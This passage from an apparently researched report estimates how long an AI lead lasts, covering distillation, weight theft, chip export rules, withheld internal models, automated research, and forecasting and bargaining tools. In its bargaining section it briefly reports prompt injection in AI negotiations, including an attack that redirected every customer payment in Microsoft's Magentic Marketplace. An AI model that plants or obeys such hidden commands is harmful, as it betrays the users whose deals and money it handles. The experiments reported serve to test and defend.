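The published advisory doesn't prove this, and part of it cannot be right as written. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, or combined evidence from different periods. Either way, the list is not evidence about how DeepSeek built the January version of R1 that surprised American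 labs.

On 30 September, OpenAI described a separate campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign began in early July and aimed to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed Moonshot.

### China's reply and the problem of proof

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. It had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. That charge of double standards doesn't answer the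 complaint about broken terms of use, since Chinese developers of open-weight models generally allow others to build on them.

According to 佘, Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from original work on the model's architecture, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and new ways of handling long texts. Moonshot could not have learned these methods from a teacher model's answers, so it must have developed them itself or taken them from published research. But a lab can design its own architecture and still train the model on answers from another lab's model.

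SCSP concedes that benchmarks cannot show how much of a model's improvement came from distillation and how much from original engineering. Comparing models directly may not show this either. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) scored the similarity of 32 open-weight models from 0 to 1. Models trained separately on the same data scored 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models adapted from one shared base. Correcting for shared vocabulary brought the scores to 0.35 and 0.33. Two models can therefore be similar because they learned from the same text, even if neither developer copied the other.

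### A partial test: the quiet months before Kimi K3.1 Pro

If Chinese labs depended heavily on distillation, they should have slowed down when American labs made it harder. For a while they seemed to, releasing mostly smaller and cheaper models after Kimi K3 in July while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all brought out stronger ones. 佘 writes that many observers took this as confirmation of the copying accusations. On 23 October, Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale, which was only about two months behind the leaders.

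The silence is weak evidence that the defences worked. It also lasted only 70 days, less than it seemed, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Moonshot released K2.5 in January and three more versions by late October, so a three-month wait was normal for it.

K3.1 Pro's release is somewhat better evidence, because it rules out the most extreme view of distillation. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind gets about 80% of its progress from the leader's knowledge. If Moonshot had been getting all of that knowledge through distillation, and the new defences had stopped distillation completely, its progress should have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier speed. Moonshot did not slow nearly that much.

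But Moonshot could still have relied partly on distillation. The defences may have stopped only some of it, and Moonshot could have kept using answers it had collected earlier. K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of K3, so it may have inherited whatever K3 learned from American models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that Chinese labs lock in gains with each generation of models they distil. A better test would need a Chinese model built from scratch long after the defences were introduced, and a reliable estimate of how much copying the defences had stopped.

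### Models that outsiders cannot query

A follower can't distill a model without access to its answers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that many people therefore expect the practice to end as American labs delay or restrict their best models. Those who expect this may underestimate how much followers can learn from other models that are still on sale.

A lab that withholds its own model gains little protection from distillation if another lab sells one that is nearly as good. Z.ai presumably couldn't query Claude Mythos Preview, for example, yet GLM-5.3 came close to its hacking ability about four months later. According to the September advisory, Z.ai had by mid-2026 collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, the closest rival to Mythos then on general sale. GPT-5.5's safeguards should have blocked many dangerous answers, but Z.ai could still have learned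 general coding and planning skills from it.

A government's bargaining tool would be harder to copy if only that government's diplomats could use it. The other side would see perhaps a few dozen of the tool's proposals in a round of talks, while Gudibande and colleagues needed 6,000 examples to copy a simple skill. A tool sold commercially would be much easier to copy, especially since bargaining over trade terms is the kind of narrow skill for which distillation works best.

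### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a model's weights would get the full benefit of the leader's spending on training it. With enough chips and competent engineers, a rival government could probably run the model within days or weeks. It would then have the leader's capability as of the day of the theft and could train the model further for its own purposes.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides the standard way to describe how well a lab protects its weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to attacking the hardware supply chain, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

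| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers working alone or opportunistically |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no lab could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. In its April 2025 scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated, without an audit, that a typical leading lab was at about SL2 and working towards SL3. Anthropic tightened its protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but said they did not cover highly sophisticated insiders or state attackers who specifically targeted the company. Those are the attackers most likely to want a strategic AI tool.

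One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave its systems, so a larger model takes longer to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could send that in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about three months at one megabit per second. The limit doesn't stop someone who can copy the model to a storage drive and carry it out.

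The best-known leaks of model weights so far involved no hacking. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of an older Mistral model. Both leaks came from people outside the company that built the model, so an alliance that shares a secret model among its members takes the same risk.

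Successful espionage might never become public, so the few known cases are weak evidence of how often it happens. Even a small monthly risk adds up. If the chance of theft ending a monopoly were 2% a month, it would be 22% over a year. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate the true rate.

### Stolen designs and copied ideas

A thief who takes designs instead of weights still has to build the model. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. There is no public evidence that any rival benefited.

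The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From May 2022 he copied thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers, while secretly working with companies in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The start-up he founded never became a leading AI lab. As with the Soviet atomic bomb, a design is of limited use until someone has built the factories or data centres it needs.

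Followers can also work out a great deal from public information. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, sometimes using several times less compute. In both cases, as after Hiroshima, the followers already knew the idea worked.

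But even a lab that understood a new technique perfectly on the day of its release might still need three months of computing time to train a model with it, by Epoch AI's illustration. In practice labs take longer, because they also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai both use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying ideas has not saved them from doing most of the research.

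### Staff who change employers

Hiring can bring a follower the tacit knowledge that spies cannot steal, such as a feel for which experiments are worth running. In chipmaking, for example, Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at the Taiwanese company TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined its rival Samsung. A Taiwanese court found that he had passed on TSMC's secrets and barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he moved to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which began mass-producing a much more advanced type of chip about two years later. Liang did not do this alone, but SMIC had struggled with the previous type for years.

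Researchers who left large AI labs to start their own companies have sometimes released competitive models within months. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in April 2023, and five months later it released a small model that beat a Meta model almost twice its size on standard benchmarks. Anthropic took longer to reach the front of the field. Former OpenAI employees, including some who had led the work on GPT-3, founded the company in early 2021. Its models first scored above GPT-4 on many benchmarks in March 2024, three years later and one year after GPT-4's release.

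Some senior researchers have moved from American labs to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind for ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent later that year. Chen and Li report that by September 2026 a Tencent model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Usage depends on price as well as ability, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much Yao's knowledge helped Tencent.

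Chinese labs don't necessarily need such recruits. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. Hiring also helps the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

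Employers can delay this kind of copying, but not for long. California, where most leading American labs are based, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year. The best followers are mostly four to eight months behind, so a year is long enough for many of the secrets a researcher knows to become common knowledge. The researcher's skill at training large models would still be valuable to the next employer.

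## What could lengthen an AI lead: chips, withheld models and automated research

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Under plausible assumptions about how fast AI is becoming more efficient, this advantage would give it a lead of nine to thirteen months, somewhat longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. A leading lab can extend its lead, probably by one to three months at present, by keeping its best models to itself. It may also be able to extend its lead by using AI to speed up its research, though there is little evidence that this has happened yet.

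### From chips to months

Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and both spend the same share of it on their best model. The follower can match the leader's current model once extra chips and better algorithms have multiplied its effective compute by *R*. Effective compute is the amount of calculation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is

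lag = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which makes *R* 7.2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A follower with a fixed stock of chips would therefore need ln 7.2 / ln 6 = 1.1 years, or 13 months, for efficiency gains to offset the compute gap.

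Followers also buy more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the follower's stock of computing power grows at that rate, *g* is 6 × 2.5 = 15 and the lag falls to nine months.

The ratio depends heavily on which chips the analyst counts.

| What is compared | Ratio | Lag if the follower's chips are fixed | Lag if they grow 2.5 times a year |
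|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese shares, if the 10% omits smuggled chips | 4.8 | 11 months | 7 months |
| US and Chinese shares as published | 7.2 | 13 months | 9 months |
| The world's largest AI data centre and one of China's largest | 14 | 18 months | 12 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 26 | 22 months | 14 months |
| The same, if Huawei makes 1% as much as Nvidia | 100 | 31 months | 20 months |

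The first row uses Epoch AI's median estimate that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The last two rows show what might happen if China had to rely on its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

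Even so, a ratio of 100 gives a lag of less than three years, because the lag grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Halving a follower's chips adds only three months to its lag if its stock is growing, and less than five months if the stock is fixed. Export controls on chips can lengthen a lead, but each further cut in the follower's supply must be very large to add much time.

The calculated lag is also sensitive to *g*, the annual growth in effective training compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates this growth at over 10 times a year, or over 30 times including the improvements developers make after the main training stage. At 30 times a year, the calculated lag is seven months, which happens to match the measured average.

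### Why Chinese labs are closer than the formula predicts

With *g* at 15, a seven-month lag implies a ratio of US to Chinese compute of about five instead of seven. Chinese companies' use of chips outside China explains part of the difference. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the US government's allegation that Moonshot bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. Around 18% of the world's AI compute is in neither the United States nor China. If a third of that served Chinese companies, the ratio would be 4.5 and the lag just under seven months.

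Distillation shortens the lag too. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs. If distillation saved a follower two-thirds of the compute it needed, the formula would give a lag of four months instead of nine. Most measured lags are longer than four months, so either the typical saving is smaller or something else is slowing followers down. One possible cause is secrecy about algorithms. The formula assumes that both sides get each efficiency improvement at the same time, but a leading lab may keep its best methods to itself for months.

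Comparing national totals may also be misleading. On 4 December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world when they came out, took under 10²⁶ operations each to train. About 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do that in a month. China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025, so a well-funded Chinese lab could probably assemble enough for one such run. A chip shortage is more likely to limit the lab's experiments before the final run and its ability to serve customers afterwards.

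### The rule on remote access

American export controls originally covered chips shipped to China, which left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule in November to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre supplying Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres already supplying more than this have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

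Moonshot reacted within days by giving up a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

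A longer interval between releases lengthens the leader's monopoly even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. Suppose Moonshot is two months behind on the day of each major release. A capability that the leader gained exactly two months before a release stays exclusive for two months, while one gained slightly later stays exclusive until the next release. With a release every six months, the average is five months and the maximum eight. With a release every year, the average is eight months and the maximum fourteen. Between major releases, smaller upgrades such as Kimi K3.1 Pro or releases from other Chinese labs would reduce these figures.

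But the other labs may be slower as well. The same story reports that Z.ai has delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. It did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on American labs' defences against distillation, and thought the chip rule could push the release into 2027. This is only one person's account, but it is better evidence that the defences work than the quiet months before K3.1 Pro.

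If the rule completely froze Chinese labs' supply of chips while the American stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the lead would lengthen with time. The formula would then give a lag of 13 months for a model the leader has today and 19 months for one it builds a year from now. A complete freeze is unlikely. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already ended up in China. It adds that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

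The US government has also reversed its export policy on AI chips several times. It introduced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce the system. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule that made it easier to sell China the H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By the formula, adding that many to the stock of about two million H100 equivalents would have cut China's lag by about four months. A forecast covering several years should allow for at least one such reversal.

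### Models that labs keep to themselves

The formula gives the lag between equally prompt labs, so any hidden lead comes on top of it. Let *P* be the public lag, from the leader's release to the follower's. If the leader kept its model in-house for *H* months before release, and the follower kept its own for *F* months, then the time during which only the leader had a working version was

monopoly = *H* + *P* − *F*.

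For example, a leader might finish a model and wait three months to release it. If a follower releases a comparable model six months after that, having waited one month, the monopoly lasted eight months. If both labs wait equally long, the gap between releases equals the length of the monopoly. There is no good data on how long Chinese labs wait, but they have less reason to hold back a model that is already behind the leaders'.

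American labs have in the past delayed model releases by about six weeks to ten months. The newest evidence is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), charts the company's progress since 2023. The Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) points out that the charts include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released by 5 December. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart two weeks earlier that included an unreleased model from November.

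The August model was more than three months old by then. It may have been an experiment Anthropic never meant to sell, and some of what made it good may have gone into Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. The November model is clearer evidence of a hidden lead because its overall score is well above Fable 5.2's, but it was at most five weeks old. These ages, together with Shlegeris's guess that inside access is worth 2.5 months, suggest that a leading lab is now typically one to three months ahead of what it sells. A model the lab keeps for itself could stay hidden much longer.

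### What makes a lab release a model or hold it back

Revenue is the strongest reason to release a new model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI as of October, and both need that income to pay for chips. A lab that kept its best model in-house would have to sell an older one, and customers could move to a competitor. But chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. If a new model is expensive to run and very good at research, a lab short of chips may do better to use it internally for a few months before releasing it.

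Once OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, Anthropic could no longer keep that level of hacking ability exclusive by withholding Mythos Preview. But releasing a model helps followers, who can distil it and learn from it what is possible. Labs worry about helping competitors even when they share information for safety reasons. In November METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect details that could help other developers.

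Regulation could lengthen hidden leads by accident. A law that required tests or a licence before release, but did not cover internal use, would give the leader extra months with a model that nobody else could use or query. A limit on the models themselves would shorten the lead. Pachocki has proposed that labs agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and stop at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. If the leaders kept to such limits and the followers did not, the followers would catch up. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a lab could keep improving its models without reaching the next limit.

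### How automated research could widen a lead

AI systems already write much of the code at leading labs. If they could also choose research questions, design experiments and interpret the results, each improvement in a lab's models could speed up its research, which would improve the models again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 analysis by Eth and Davidson, examines whether this loop would speed up or die out.

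The answer depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so software that is twice as efficient provides twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 19% longer and progress slows down. Eth and Davidson conclude from past rates of improvement that the loop could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

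The strongest objections are that experiments need chips and that large models take weeks or months to train, and adding AI researchers does not easily remove either limit. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden) adds two further limits to its model. Adding researchers who work in parallel increases progress less than proportionally, and software can improve only up to some physical or mathematical limit. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also considers slower loops in which AI designs better chips or helps to manufacture more of them.

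Faster research does not necessarily make a monopoly last longer. For example, a leader and a follower might be six months apart, each improving by 14 points a year on the ECI, so that the gap is 7 points. The leader then automates its research and doubles its rate of improvement. If the follower does the same when it reaches the same level six months later, the gap grows to 14 points. The leader then has more exclusive capabilities at any one time, but the follower still gets each one six months after the leader.

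The monopoly lasts longer only if the follower cannot speed up in the same way. If the follower stays at 14 points a year, it will need 18 months to match what the leader has a year after automating, and the lag will keep growing. A follower might fail to speed up because it has too few chips to run thousands of AI researchers, or because the leader withholds the model that does the research. Chips and secrecy would therefore matter more after automation than they do now. If the leader sells the model, followers can use it to speed up their own work.

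### What the labs report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and measures share of work, not speed. Even if Claude's 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. At that speed, Anthropic's lead over a follower that got no help from AI would grow by about four months a year, but real followers can use open-weight models and sometimes Claude itself.

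Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. The lab credited the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and investment. In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

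Both statements could be true if the gains came after the period the report covered, or if Kavukcuoglu was counting any use of AI in development. The October report is better evidence because it includes measurements, while an executive discussing new products has reason to be enthusiastic. However, a lab gaining a lead through automation would have good reasons not to publish evidence of it.

Outside tests are inconclusive. Epoch AI found in October, using its InnovationEval benchmark, that the leading models could not yet automate AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports fast gains in public models' research skills and growing difficulty in measuring them. METR had much better access when it studied Anthropic, but found that much of the evidence fitted several explanations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also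 very unsure what it meant. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, above the trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

Ho and colleagues have shown that putting benchmarks on a common scale can reveal a rapid acceleration in AI progress. But if a lab used its best model only for research, outsiders would see the acceleration months late.

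## Forecasting and bargaining tools: what a rival needs to match them

A rival could probably match the software of the best AI forecasting tool within eight months. Judging by current leaderboards, another leading developer would need under three months, and a developer of open-weight models would need five to eight. Bargaining software may spread about as quickly, though nobody measures it regularly enough to be sure. But private records of past talks, a proven track record and the trust of officials could each take years to acquire.

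### What a tool includes besides the model

Much of the value of both tools comes from what their developers and users add to the general model. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Part | Example | Time a rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| General model | Claude, GPT or Kimi | 2 to 10 months |
| Software around the model | News search, instructions, combining several answers | Weeks to months |
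| Specialised training | Practice on thousands of past questions | Weeks to months |
| Computing budget | Chips to run the tool | Little, for forecasting |
| Private data | Records of past offers, diplomatic cables | Years, unless stolen |
| Tested procedures | Results on questions like the ones that matter | Months to years |
| Officials who use it | Negotiators who know when to trust it | Years |

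Forecasting performance depends heavily on the software built around a model. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that the five best bots in one tournament beat a plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question. The plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good software added as much as roughly nine months of model progress. But this software was fairly easy to write. Some of the top ten bots took under 40 hours to build, and hobbyists regularly finished in the top five.

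Much of the gain comes from giving the model up-to-date information. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), research tools improved the score of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.805 to 0.655 (lower is better), a change almost twice as large as the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 questions without these tools and found that newer or more expensive versions of Claude did not forecast significantly better.

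Specialised training is also cheap. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) estimates that training a small open forecasting model, including all the experiments, took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost $50,000. The start-up Mantic trained an open-weight OpenAI model to forecast as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, though apparently only in tests on past questions.

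The tool also costs little to run. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes buying a forecast for $8 that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. A government could ask a thousand such questions a day for about $3 million a year.

### How forecasts are scored

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it, the score is the average of

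(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a tool gives ten events an 80% chance each, and eight of them happen. It scores 0.04 on each of those eight and 0.64 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.16. A tool that gave all ten events a 70% chance would score 0.17, only 0.01 more, even though each of its forecasts was 10 percentage points below the share of events that happened.

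In general, if the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second part is the square of the forecaster's own error, so a forecaster who scores 0.01 worse than a perfect one is typically off by 10 percentage points.

### AI against the best human forecasters

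The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute expected models to catch up in late 2026.

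They did so slightly sooner. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Metaculus runs a separate contest on new questions, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. A score below zero means the bots did worse.

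| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' latest lead over the bots was far too small to be statistically significant. The best individual forecasters are still human, but their advantage is shrinking. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

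The ForecastBench result is weaker than it looks. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute compares improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

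The other reason is that forecasters see a recent market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 sets of forecasts and found 442 were significantly worse than repeating that price. None was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Without the price, the benchmark's own simple models did only slightly better than always answering 50%.

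Those models had no research tools, so a real forecasting tool would do better. But the public tests supply market prices, and there is no market price for what a foreign cabinet will accept next week. For that question, a government's own intelligence matters more.

### How long the best forecaster stays ahead

Dividing a gap in points by the usual improvement of 0.9 points a month gives a rough lag in months. The first two rows below use scores from the Metaculus leaderboard, for which Metaculus runs each general model with the same simple instructions. The other rows use scores from Metaculus's spring tournament.

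| Leader and follower | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 (open-weight) | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek 3.2 (open-weight) | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| The two best specialised bots | 0.6 | 0.7 |

These are all models from 2025, and the margins of error are wide. GPT-5.1's true average in the tournament could be from 7 to 15 points and DeepSeek's from 4 to 11, so DeepSeek may not have been behind. Release dates give a similar lag for Kimi K2, whose reasoning version came out almost seven months after OpenAI's o3, the earliest model on the leaderboard with a higher score, released in April 2025. The second developer's lag is much shorter by release date, since Google released Gemini 3 Pro six days before Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

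Specialised forecasting systems have been no more exclusive. *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) reported that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Most of the evidence came from questions that had already resolved, where a search can accidentally turn up the answer. Even if the claim was right, three other developers had reached the same level by July 2026, so the AIA system was alone for at most eight months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts ordinary chatbots only about six months behind the specialised systems.

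A government could still have a private lead in the forecasts it needs most. Ministers usually want to know what will happen *if* they do something, such as raise a tariff. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts told him that they expect AI to improve gradually, but that it is still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. The institute was still working on a better measure in November 2026, so a breakthrough would not show up on the current leaderboards.

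### What experiments show about bargaining

Bargaining tools have a longer history but no comparable leaderboard. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Over 40 online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average. Cicero combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program. Meta trained it to converse using messages from about 40,000 human games, which the company obtained from a gaming website. A foreign ministry's equivalent would be decades of confidential records, which a rival could not buy.

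The largest experiment on AI negotiation so far is an MIT tournament described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025). People from around the world wrote instructions for AI agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents, which asked questions and expressed gratitude, reached more deals. Dominant agents got a larger share of each deal they made but more often failed to reach one. Some entrants used prompt injection, hiding commands in a message to manipulate the other side's AI.

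The entrants competed by writing text instructions for negotiating agents. A rival that obtained the winning instructions could use them the same day, and could probably work out much of their content by watching the agent negotiate.

Later experiments varied the model. In Anthropic's Project Deal, described in 2026, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and made 186 real deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. The stronger model got prices two or three dollars better per item, on goods that typically sold for under $20. That is a large percentage difference, but haggling over used goods is much simpler than trade talks.

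Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulated 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. Prompt injection redirected all of the customers' payments when their agents ran on GPT-4o or on either of two small open-weight models, but Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. A follower whose bargaining tool is nearly as good on average could still lose badly to an opponent that knows the tool's weakness.

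Persuasion is a related skill. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), is more useful for estimating how fast the skill spreads. It tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. With such training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

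A follower could therefore copy much of this skill without having the best general model. But success with voters or donors is weak evidence about treaty talks, because members of the public can change their minds freely, while a diplomat has instructions from a government and time to consult it.

### Whether a small gap in scores matters

On ForecastBench, models have improved by about 0.016 Brier points a year, so a follower six months behind would score about 0.008 worse. If the leader's forecasts were as good as possible, the follower's would typically differ from them by about 9 percentage points.

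An error of that size changes a decision only when the choice is close. Suppose a government can hold out for better terms, gaining $100 million if the other side gives way and losing $150 million if the talks collapse. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%. If the true chance is 65%, holding out gains $12.5 million on average, but a government whose tool puts the chance at 56% would settle and miss that gain. If the true chance is 85% and the weaker tool puts it at 76%, the government would hold out with either estimate.

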